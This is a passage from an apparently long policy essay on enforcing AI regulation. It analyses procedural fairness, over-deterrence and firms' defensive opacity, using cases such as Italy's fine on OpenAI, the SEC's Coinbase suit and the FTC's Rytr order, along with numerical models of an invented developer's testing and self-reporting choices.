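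One judge dissented, arguing that the Italian courts had not examined everything, because they checked whether the authority's technical assessment was reasonable but did not substitute their own. This matters for AI because disputes will often be about whether a developer's tests were good enough. If judges defer to the regulator's engineers on that question, the later review adds little accuracy where mistakes are most likely.

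### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The case against OpenAI in Italy shows what happens when an agency fines first and a court reviews the fine later. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened the case on its own initiative after press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on March 20, 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days after the fault, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The Garante lifted the ban on April 11, on conditions that included an information campaign in the Italian media.

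The slower procedure then began in January 2024, when the Garante sent OpenAI formal charges. It received a written defense in March and held a hearing in April. On November 2 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign, a decision it announced in December. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the fault, had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had told users too little, had no system for checking their age, and had never run the campaign ordered in 2023.

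OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, provided OpenAI arranged a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. A year later, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on the first ground and did not consider the other nine. Under EU data protection law, a company with one European base answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT appeared, so every national authority could act. But on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante sent its charges, the Irish authority formally recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary and became the lead authority.

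The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before the lead authority changed. The judge disagreed, relying on a joint opinion by Europe's data protection authorities that pending cases move to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the breaches in detail just to decide which authority had jurisdiction. Other national authorities had sent their files to Ireland.

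Three years after the fault, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Garante's decision the only final one of its kind in Europe. The paper doubts that the fine was proportionate, since it was close to the €20 million fine against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, for mass surveillance, but considers the breaches themselves hard to contest. Ireland could still pursue them. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) quotes an estimate by the campaign group noyb that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies.

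The case does not fully support either approach. The temporary ban, which is as close to enforcement-first as European regulators usually come, won commitments from OpenAI in twelve days. The fine came with notice, a written defense and a hearing, and it achieved nothing. However, the Garante lost because it lacked the authority to impose the fine, not because of those safeguards. A quick fine in the summer of 2023 would have avoided the problem. The judge also noted that any national authority may still take provisional measures when it needs to act urgently, so the ruling restricts the slower fining procedure but leaves those measures available.

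The procedure did spare OpenAI from paying money that a court later found the Garante had no power to demand, and the guarantee meant that Italy would have received its €15 million if the appeal had failed. Suspending a fine against a guarantee is an inexpensive compromise between the two approaches, at least for a company that can get a bank guarantee.

### Knowing the rule beforehand

A hearing helps a firm only if the firm can argue that it followed the rule, and to do that it must have known what the rule was. American courts call this requirement fair notice. The test in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) is whether a person of ordinary intelligence could have known that the conduct was forbidden. Agencies often write rules in advance and invite comments, but they can also announce a new interpretation of an old law in a case against a particular firm, which critics call regulation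 by enforcement.

The best-known dispute about this was over the SEC's treatment of cryptocurrency. If a digital coin or token is a security, like a share, the businesses that trade it must register with the SEC. The SEC applied a 1946 Supreme Court test, under which people buy a security when they invest in a common enterprise expecting profits from the efforts of others. In July 2022 Coinbase, a large trading platform, asked the SEC for rules on how this test applied to digital assets. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for failing to register, and refused the request that December, giving its reasons in a single paragraph.

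Coinbase complained of mixed signals from the SEC. In May 2021 the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler, told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework and that only Congress could really fix this, but in August he said there was a lot of clarity about the law. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, was not persuaded by the complaint. In *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), Judge Ambro wrote that individual commissioners do not speak for the SEC, as Coinbase had itself told investors. The SEC had officially warned in a 2017 report that some digital assets were securities. The court sent the SEC's refusal to write rules back for a better explanation but would not order the agency to write them. A firm that lacked fair notice should raise that as a defense when the agency sues it.

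The judges had good reasons for leaving agencies this freedom. An agency may not foresee a problem, or may not yet understand it well enough to fix a rule, and both are likely with AI. The US National Labor Relations Board has made nearly all its law through individual cases. But Coinbase also had a reasonable argument when it said that it needed to know how the securities laws applied to a given asset, and that the SEC had told it only that they sometimes did. Similarly, a developer told to take "adequate" precautions knows that the rule applies to it but not what it must do to comply.

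Judge Bibas agreed with the result but thought the SEC's conduct raised a serious constitutional problem, because "due process guarantees fair notice". Ropes & Gray's *Third Circuit Coinbase Decision Pressures SEC on Crypto Rulemaking* (2025) reports his suggestion that courts might bar "enforcement-by-surprise". According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, he also objected that the SEC had used Coinbase's own screening of assets as evidence that the company knew the law. By the SEC's reasoning, a firm that had never checked whether it was complying would have been harder to sue.

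Coinbase never got a full hearing on the defense that the Third Circuit recommended. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the SEC (2025) dropped the suit while a new task force considered how to regulate crypto. The SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, said that the agency's views had been "largely expressed through enforcement actions without engaging the general public" (Markets Media, *SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase*, 2025).

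The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a shorter version of the same dispute over an AI product. Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, one of which drafted customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive shoppers. A user could type a few words and get a detailed review containing facts the user had never mentioned, and 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC voted 3–2 to approve an order barring the company from offering any service for generating reviews.

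The two dissenters objected that the FTC had not identified a single published review, but their larger complaint was about notice. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a company that sells a tool with honest uses breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. Otherwise, he argued, the makers of pencils and printers would be liable too. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that agencies can use settlements to advance theories that courts would probably reject, and that other companies then change their behavior to fit those theories.

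Holyoak's point seems right, and it applies to any sanction that a firm accepts without contesting it, including the deferred prosecutions described in the previous section. The safeguards in this section work only if someone uses them, and a small company may find it cheaper to drop a product than to fight a case it would win. The pencil comparison is less convincing. Few honest people need 10,000 reviews, and a regulator whose job is to prevent harm cannot always wait until a false review is published. But if the FTC wanted to forbid unlimited review generators, it could have proposed a rule and let the industry comment.

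Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 the commission voted 2–0 to withdraw the order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the complaint had described no violation. It also cited the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the agency to revisit any order that unduly burdened AI innovation.

Coinbase and Rytr both escaped because the officials changed. A change of officials is a poor substitute for a court ruling, since it doesn't settle what the law requires and the next majority can reverse course. Defenders of procedural fairness usually worry about officials who punish their political enemies, a charge that also arose when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The Coinbase and Rytr cases suggest another worry, that a firm facing a sanction may do best to delay until friendlier officials arrive, which long procedures make easier.

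### Whether fair treatment produces obedience

The remaining argument for safeguards is that people obey authorities they consider fair. If that is true, safeguards would offset part of their cost, because the regulator would need fewer inspectors and fines.

The idea that fair procedures improve compliance owes most to the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone about their dealings with the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the authorities legitimate reported obeying more, and this mattered more than how likely they thought they were to get caught. Their view of the authorities depended less on whether they had won or lost than on whether the process had seemed fair. They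 cared about having a chance to speak and about whether officials seemed neutral, polite and honest.

*Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), by Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, reviews the research on whether fair treatment by the police leads people to obey the law. Nagin and Telep accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate tend to obey the law, but they argued that nobody had shown these links to be causal. Law-abiding people may have better encounters with the police, or a better opinion of them. Governments need to know whether changing how officials behave would change how much people obey, and opinion surveys cannot establish that.

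In a later experiment, reported in *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), David Weisburd, Telep and colleagues randomly chose which officers in three American cities received 40 hours of training in fair treatment, and sent them to randomly assigned high-crime streets. Recorded crime on those streets was 14% lower than on streets with untrained officers, and arrests fell by more than 60%. However, residents did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate. Fair treatment may well reduce crime, but perhaps not by making the police seem more legitimate, as Tyler argues.

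For regulated businesses, the closest evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied them as the federal government began inspecting homes against 31 national standards. Their *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) reports interviews with the chief executives of 410 homes about the chance of detection and the likely punishment. The deterrence model explained little of the difference in compliance between homes. Executives who thought government inspectors would detect a breach complied somewhat better, but the expected severity of the punishment made no clear difference. The paper mills likewise reacted much more to whether anybody was fined than to the amount.

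*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996) tested whether fairness predicted compliance better. It divided procedural justice into several parts and compared each with the nursing home's compliance at a later inspection, which reduces the risk that a good result had shaped the executive's opinion of the inspectors. Only process control, the executive's sense of having had a real say in how the inspection went, predicted compliance. Other qualities that Tyler's theory treats as important, such as impartiality, had no detectable effect.

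The study offers useful but modest support, because it was not an experiment and an executive who felt able to influence an inspection may have been a more capable manager in other ways. If the result holds, it favors letting a firm respond to the regulator's findings over more elaborate protections. The study provides no evidence that a higher standard of proof or a jury improves compliance.

It is doubtful that any of this evidence applies to large AI developers. In a nursing home, the person who talks to the inspector also runs the home and can fix what the inspector found. At a large laboratory, the regulator mostly talks to lawyers. The executives who choose the release date may never meet an official, and the engineers who run the tests do not need to. Lawyers will also appeal whenever an appeal is worth more than it costs, however politely the regulator behaved, so OpenAI's ten grounds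 of appeal in Rome do not show whether it felt fairly treated.

The evidence from paper mills supports the same conclusion, since mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections. The telephone companies paid the FCC's fines before any jury had heard their cases, and they said they did so out of concern for their reputation and their relations with a regulator they would have to deal with again. These are prudential reasons to pay, and they can apply even when the regulator is unfair.

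Fairness could still matter to the people inside an AI company. An engineer deciding whether to report a skipped test has to trust that the regulator will listen and will not ruin her employer over a misunderstanding. Like the people Tyler interviewed, she is an individual and not a company. No study has tested this at an AI laboratory. If it is true, the gain would be better information for the regulator, not greater obedience by the company, and it would depend on what the engineer had heard about the regulator's earlier cases.

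## Over-deterrence: when lawful and useful activity stops

A firm that does not expect a fair hearing can protect itself by giving up anything the authority might object to. The law is often meant to have this effect. It is over-deterrence only if firms give up lawful, worthwhile activity because they fear sanctions. An activity is worthwhile if its benefits to everyone, including people outside the firm, exceed the harm it does plus the cost of reasonable precautions. Excessive precautions also count as over-deterrence, because needless testing delays people's use of a product.

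People often use "over-deterrence" for two other things. The first is the ordinary cost of complying. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, drops a small model because the hacking tests would cost more than the model could earn. Tarn would drop it even if it knew that the regulator never sanctioned developers that had run the tests. The rule may be too expensive, but fairer hearings would not bring the model back. The second is stopping an activity that ought to stop. If Tarn's model is good at hacking and Tarn cannot control it, the threat of a fine is working if it keeps the model off the market.

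Suppose Tarn runs the tests, finds nothing alarming, and still holds the model back because it cannot tell whether the regulator will call the tests adequate. That is over-deterrence, and a guarantee against wrongful sanctions would end it. Such cases are hard to count because a product that never launches leaves little public record. The FTC's order stopped Rytr from selling its review generator, but nobody knows how many other companies dropped similar tools after reading it.

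### Too much care or too little

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a 1985 working paper for the FTC by Calfee and Craswell, models a firm that must decide how careful to be before it knows how much care a court will require. They published the model in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Uncertainty weakens the firm's reason to take care, because a careless firm may escape punishment. But it also means that each extra precaution makes a penalty less likely, which gives the firm a reason to do more than the law requires.

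This example shows how the balance depends on the penalty and on how wide the uncertainty is. Each week of hacking tests costs Tarn $5 million, and eight weeks is best for society. The law requires "adequate" tests. Tarn can test for 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 weeks, and it pays a fine if the regulator later decides that adequate meant longer. The regulator always notices a shortfall. Under moderate uncertainty, it will require four weeks (a 25% chance), eight (50%) or twelve (25%). Under wide uncertainty, it is equally likely to require 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16. The table gives the number of weeks that costs Tarn least.

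| Fine for testing too little | Eight weeks certain | Moderate uncertainty | Wide uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| $90 million | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| $200 million | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| $10 million per missing week | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a $90 million fine and moderate uncertainty, eight weeks of tests cost Tarn $40 million plus a 25% chance of the fine, for an expected total of $62.5 million. Twelve weeks cost $60 million and remove the risk of a fine, so Tarn runs four needless weeks of tests. Under wide uncertainty, even twelve weeks leave a 20% chance of the fine, for an expected total of $78 million. Running no tests has an expected cost of $72 million, so Tarn skips them.

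The regulator requires eight weeks on average in every column, so mistakes in opposite directions do not cancel out. Calfee and Craswell show that this can happen generally, and that multiplying the penalty when detection is unlikely, as is usually advised, can make over-compliance worse. The problem is that a firm that barely falls short is charged as if it had taken no care. Their remedy, used in the last row of the table, is to charge only for the shortfall and then multiply. A missing week costs society about $5 million at the right level of care, and the fine is twice that, so an extra week of tests saves Tarn money only if the regulator is more likely than not to require it. Under either kind of uncertainty, the chance that the regulator requires a given week is at least 60% for each of the first eight weeks and at most 40% for any later week. This is an economic argument for fitting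 the sanction to the size of the breach, which defenders of procedural fairness want for other reasons.

Uncertainty can also stop a release altogether. Suppose Tarn expects its model to earn $70 million before testing costs and fines. With a $200 million fine, the least Tarn can expect to spend on testing and fines is $40 million if the rule is certain, $60 million under moderate uncertainty and $80 million under wide uncertainty. Under wide uncertainty, Tarn would expect to lose money on the release, so it does better to abandon the model. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that more uncertainty may only slightly change how much care a firm takes while directly reducing its expected earnings. They think this explains why large corporations will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear.

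The example assumes that Tarn can pay and cares only about averages. Calfee and Craswell find that firms that dislike risk are more inclined to over-comply. A firm that could never pay $200 million has less reason to over-comply.

### Risk-taking after Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals. Its most disputed provision, Section 404, requires a listed company to assess its internal controls against fraud and error, and its outside auditor to check the assessment. Critics expected executives to become timid. William Donaldson, a former SEC chairman, predicted a "loss of risk-taking zeal".

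*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones from 1994 to 2006. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American companies cut their spending on equipment and research relative to the others, held more cash, and had steadier share prices. The changes were larger at big companies and at those that had spent heavily on research, where the internal controls it required would presumably be hardest to document. Bargeron and colleagues said they knew of no other cause specific to American companies but could not rule one out.

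Later work found a likely alternative explanation for the decline in corporate investment that had been linked to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, repeated the earlier comparison and found that the decline began in 1999, three years before Congress passed the Act. The technology bubble burst and the 2001 recession occurred during the same period. They then ran a better test, using a rule that required companies with more than $75 million in publicly traded shares to comply with Section 404 in 2004 but let smaller ones wait. Among 455 companies above and below that threshold, those that had to comply increased their investment more than the others and got better terms on bank loans.

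However, Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, used the same $75 million cutoff and found that companies subject to Section 404 produced significantly fewer patents and patent citations than exempt companies. This result and Albuquerque and Zhu's can both be true, since a company can spend as much as before but on safer projects. Albuquerque and Zhu also found that investment grew more at companies with little risk of lawsuits, and Gao and Zhang found that patents fell more at companies with a high risk. The ordinary cost of documenting controls should not depend much on the risk of a lawsuit, so this part of the effect looks more like fear of being sued.

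A fall in risk-taking is over-deterrence only if the risks were worth taking, and many of Enron's were not. Pryshchepa found in *Disciplining entrenched managers through corporate governance reform* that closer board monitoring after 2002 led companies with entrenched managers to make more risky investments, of a kind that increased the companies' value. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* and judged the evidence on lost risk-taking inconclusive.

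The evidence is clearer on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's direct costs, which were high at first, weighed most on small companies, and then fell. Large companies spent 15% to 40% less on Section 404 in the second year. Securities lawsuits rose until 2004 and soon returned to their earlier level without any change in the law, which critics had called a "litigation time bomb".

### Closed bank accounts

Banks offer a more direct example because they can avoid a risk by closing an account. American law makes banks watch for money laundering, and HSBC paid a record $1.9 billion in 2012 for failing to do so. An honest business that handles a lot of cash may bring a bank little profit but a small chance of a very large penalty. Banks call it "derisking" when they avoid such customers as a class instead of judging each one.

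The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed banks near the Mexican border. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) estimates that 80% of them, plus or minus 11 percentage points, had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. The same share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because they drew closer attention from regulators. Some of the closed accounts presumably belonged to launderers, but the survey could not show how many. The refusals are closer to over-deterrence because the banks cited regulators' attention as their reason, though they were also avoiding the ordinary cost of monitoring.

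In *Heat versus Light*, Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021) agree that banks withdrew from whole regions and trades, but present considerable evidence against excessive enforcement as the main cause. Low profits, stricter capital requirements and competition from new payment companies could all make a bank drop the same customers. The banks' explanation is also convenient for them, because blaming regulators helped to start reviews of the rules in both the United States and Europe.

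Fracassi, Lee and Roukny found in *No Country for Dirty Money?* that stronger controls on money laundering reduced trade between two countries by about 4%, mostly in goods that launderers favor. The reduction was smaller where the two countries' policies were similar. Foreign investment rose by 8%. Authorities detected 37% more laundering cases, but fraud and trafficking did not measurably fall.

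In *The Weight of Compliance*, Agca, Slutzky and Zeume study the United States. They cite a 2018 industry survey in which compliance cost small banks about 0.83% of their assets and large banks 0.08%. After enforcement became stricter, small banks shrank and large ones grew in the counties most exposed to money laundering. Total lending did not fall more there than elsewhere, and small businesses grew. Enforcement had hurt small banks without a matching loss of lending. To show that the troubles of small firms are a loss for society, one also has to show that nobody else took over their work.

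### Hazards that move to small firms

Liability sometimes shifts a dangerous activity to firms less able to compensate the people harmed, rather than stopping it. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that exposes people to diseases which appear many years later. A large company can avoid the enormous claims it expects from such work by handing it to a small, separate firm, which will have few assets and may no longer exist by the time anybody sues. The book version of their study links changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered hazardous industries.

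When a careful, solvent company gives up work it could have done safely and a firm with little to lose takes over, the first is over-deterred and the second under-deterred. *No Soul to Damn* had already described how a fine's deterrent effect is limited by what a firm can pay, and here large companies exploit that limit.

Strict liability can still be useful despite the shift. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states with different liability rules for toxic waste and found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but the number of small firms did not necessarily increase.

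### What has happened in AI, and what companies predict

Developers have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023, after the Irish data protection authority said it had not received enough information, and released it a month later with more privacy controls. In June 2024 Apple postponed Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and brought it to European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-handling Llama models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Llama models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and adapt them. Meta's license then denied the image-handling versions to companies based in the EU, so small European developers could not use them, although no regulator had threatened those developers.

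Apple blamed competition law, and the other two disputes concerned personal data. None of these cases was about the EU's AI Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, began only in August 2026. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also reports research that attributes slower releases of language models to data protection rules.

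Google's month-long delay was mostly the time compliance ordinarily takes. Meta's decision looks more like over-deterrence, because it planned to release the same models in Britain, where data protection law is almost identical. If compliance had been too expensive in the EU, it would have been too expensive in Britain too. The remaining explanations are that Meta was unsure how EU authorities would apply the law, or that it wanted to put pressure on them, since it was campaigning for looser rules at the time. An outsider cannot easily tell which mattered more.

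The claims about small and open-weight developers are mostly predictions. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for advanced models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would harm small companies, universities and open models, because the original developer might be held responsible for what others did with a modified copy. The governor vetoed the bill, so her prediction was never tested.

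Supporters of such laws reply that most of the duties fall only on very large developers. SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The milder law that California passed in 2025 keeps its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU's strictest rules cover only models that it considers a systemic risk. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model will usually fall below all of these thresholds. This is a good answer to most predictions about the new AI laws, but it does not apply to general laws on consumer protection, negligence and privacy, which have no such thresholds. The FTC, for example, pursued Rytr, a small company, under a law written long before AI.

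Thresholds also create the loophole that Ringleb and Wiggins described. A large developer could leave its riskiest work, such as building agents that attack computer systems, to a start-up below the threshold. California's law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which closes the loophole for subsidiaries but not for independent contractors. This is still a prediction for AI, though it rests on better evidence than most.

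Threats to leave a jurisdiction call for particular caution as evidence of over-deterrence. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and later that year it announced an office in Dublin. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Moving a laboratory would do little to avoid laws like the AI Act, which apply to any company selling in the EU, wherever it does its research. The Act may even cover models that a company never releases to the public, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). A developer that wants to escape the Act therefore has to give up European customers, so withheld releases are a better sign of over-deterrence than where laboratories are located.

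### Telling over-deterrence from warranted caution

When a developer holds a model back, its public explanation is weak evidence of its reasons, and its conduct is more informative. A company can blame regulators for a delay caused by its own unfinished product, or say it acted out of responsibility when its lawyers made the decision.

A developer that fears its model will help hackers has reason to hold it back everywhere, because a hacker in Texas can attack a hospital in Lyon. A developer that withholds the model only in countries with heavy sanctions is probably worried about the sanctions. Withholding it there is not over-deterrence if the stricter law is right, for instance because the model misuses people's data.

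Test results from before the decision would show whether the developer had found a danger and what it thought a fix would cost. A regulator could also publish exactly which tests it considers adequate, without lowering its requirements. If the release then goes ahead, uncertainty about the requirements was holding it back. If the developer still refuses, the reason is more likely the danger or the cost. Rivals with similar models and the same legal exposure offer another comparison, although they may be more reckless.

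The timing of a pause may not show whether fear of sanctions caused it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in 2026 until it had better safeguards, but it had recently suffered a serious incident and was facing Florida's lawsuit, so either could explain the pause. Fear of sanctions is a weaker explanation when a developer asks for restraint that no law requires. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. A leading company might also gain from slowing its rivals, which is one reason such agreements are suspect under antitrust law. But if the authorities would permit some of this cooperation, and developers avoid it only because they are unsure, fear of a sanction is preventing a useful precaution.

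## Defensive opacity: when firms look less, record less or reveal less

Defensive opacity is a firm's choice to investigate, record or disclose less so that an authority has less to use against it. A firm that fears sanctions can keep selling its product while making sure that nobody, sometimes including itself, knows much about the risks. This should worry supporters of both approaches, because a regulator that never hears about a problem can't punish it quickly or prove it at a hearing.

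The American brewer Coors paid for a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. When it disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation that officials would otherwise never have known about. The case gave other brewers a reason not to check their own emissions. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses it to show why many companies audit themselves less than they should.

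### Four forms, and the secrecy that is not one of them

The simplest form of defensive opacity is not testing. If Tarn never checks whether its model can break into hospital computers, prosecutors have no test result to show a jury. Ignorance may also be a defence where an offence requires knowledge. American courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it, but the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that he must already have believed the fact was highly probable. A developer that has never looked into a new kind of danger may not have that belief.

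A firm can also run tests without recording the results, or have its lawyers commission the work. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers in an internal investigation, though not the underlying facts. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about how companies respond to hacks. Lawyers often told technical investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who could read their findings, because a court might later order the company to hand over the report. This weakened the case against the company but left it knowing less about how to prevent another hack.

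A firm that discloses vaguely still has the information but withholds it from everyone else. Vague commitments are also hard to break. A promise to run "appropriate evaluations" before every release is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a named test.

The last form of defensive opacity is over-reporting, which looks like transparency. A firm can report everything, including trivial faults, so that no one can accuse it of hiding anything, and leave the regulator to find the serious problem among thousands of others. The firm may not intend to deceive.

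Some secrecy is legitimate. A developer should not publish the prompts its testers used to get a model to help design a weapon, or the details of a security hole it has not yet closed, and it may fairly keep its training methods from rivals. In each case the firm knows the facts, and a regulator bound to confidentiality could see them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, follows this reasoning. It lets developers black out parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Security is a much weaker reason for withholding test results even from the regulator, and it does not justify failing to run the test.

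### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Economists first worked out the theory for crimes by employees, for which American companies are liable. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) argued that this liability can discourage a company from monitoring its employees, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) restates the argument. Monitoring deters some employees, which reduces the company's expected fines. But it also produces records that the government can subpoena, which increases expected fines by making the government more likely to discover the crimes that still occur.

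In one example, a company can monitor its staff fully or not at all. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each crime, so the company can expect to pay one fine (5 × 1/5). With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company can expect to pay one and a half fines (3 × 1/2). Monitoring prevents two crimes but leaves the company worse off, even before counting the cost of monitoring. A bigger fine would not change the company's choice, because it would raise both expected totals in the same proportion.

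Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to set a high penalty and reduce it, though not to zero, for a company that monitors, investigates and reports as it should. A company that paid nothing would have less reason to prevent crimes in ways a court cannot easily judge, such as not tying bonuses to short-term profits. The scheme depends on courts knowing how much monitoring is enough. Arlen and Kraakman accept that uncertainty about this can lead companies to police themselves too much or too little, and AI developers would face a good deal of that uncertainty.

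A firm that already knows it has broken a rule presents an easier problem. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that the authority can offer such a firm a guaranteed penalty no larger than the one it expects if it keeps quiet. When Tarn first considered skipping its tests, its expected penalty was $60 million. If the regulator offers to charge any developer that confesses $59 million, Tarn will confess. Skipping the tests becomes only slightly cheaper, so the rule deters about as well as before, and the regulator can spend its time on developers that have not confessed. A risk-averse firm also benefits from replacing an uncertain penalty with a known one. The offer works only while keeping quiet carries a higher expected penalty than confessing. If the regulator dismisses its investigators because confessions are coming in, the chance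 of detection falls and confessing for $59 million costs more than keeping quiet.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they did. An AI developer may have to pay for a test to find out, a problem that Pfaff and Sanchirico studied. The regulator then has to persuade the firm to test as well as to confess, and persuading it to test takes a much bigger discount on the penalty.

Suppose Tarn is already selling a model, and the law fines any developer whose model has a serious hacking flaw, whether or not the developer knew. There is a 25% chance that Tarn's model has such a flaw, and a test that would reveal it costs $2 million. The fine is $200 million. If the flaw exists and Tarn never tests, the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it. If Tarn tests, finds the flaw and says nothing, the chance is 30%, because a record exists and several engineers have seen it. Fixing the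 flaw would protect the public but would not undo the breach.

Without a test, Tarn expects to pay 25% × 10% × $200 million, or $5 million. If it tests and stays silent, it expects to pay $2 million for the test plus 25% × 30% × $200 million, or $17 million in all. The table shows its expected cost, in millions of dollars, under different rules.

| Tarn's choice | Full fine | 75% discount for reporting | 95% discount for reporting | 75% discount, and a $600 million fine if it never tested |
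|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not test | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Test and say nothing | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Test and report | 52 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 14.5 |

With a 75% discount, Tarn would report the flaw if it found it by chance, since paying $50 million for certain is better than a 30% chance of paying $200 million. It still would not test for it, because testing becomes the cheapest choice only when the fine for a reported flaw drops below $12 million, a discount of more than 94%.

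A 95% discount cuts the expected cost of a flaw to Tarn from $20 million to $10 million, which gives Tarn less reason to build the model carefully. The rule in the last column of the table avoids this by tripling the penalty when the regulator finds a flaw that the developer never looked for. The right multiple here is three because the regulator is a third as likely to find such a flaw as one the developer did look for. Under this rule Tarn tests and reports, and each flaw costs it $50 million. This is essentially Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution, though a small developer may not be able to pay $600 million.

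Testing before release is more attractive, because Tarn could then fix the flaw and never commit the breach. On the same figures, it would test first if it expected the fix to cost less than $12 million. For a leading model, a few weeks' delay could cost far more than that.

The regulator may not know whether a firm investigated itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest inferring this from how the violation came to light. In their example, the regulator has a 30% chance of catching a firm that investigated itself and a 15% chance of catching one that did not. Among the firms it catches, 70% of those that investigated have left a revealing document, compared with 20% of the others. The regulator should therefore fine a firm less when it finds such a document. If the fine is one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one, a firm's expected fine equals the harm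 whether or not it investigated. They also propose an additional fine for harms that a firm would have fixed if it had known about them.

Prosecutors usually treat a memo showing that managers knew about a danger as making the offence worse, and a strict criminal lawyer would say that they should. But if the law punishes knowing much more heavily than not knowing, firms learn not to write such memos. One way to address both concerns is to punish a firm heavily for knowing about a danger and doing nothing, moderately for never having looked, and lightly for finding a problem and reporting it.

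### What self-disclosure discounts have achieved

The longest trial of these ideas is the EPA's Audit Policy, issued in December 1995. If a firm finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it within 60 days, the EPA waives the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. If the firm found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. In either case, the firm may still have to give up what it gained from the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or threatened serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

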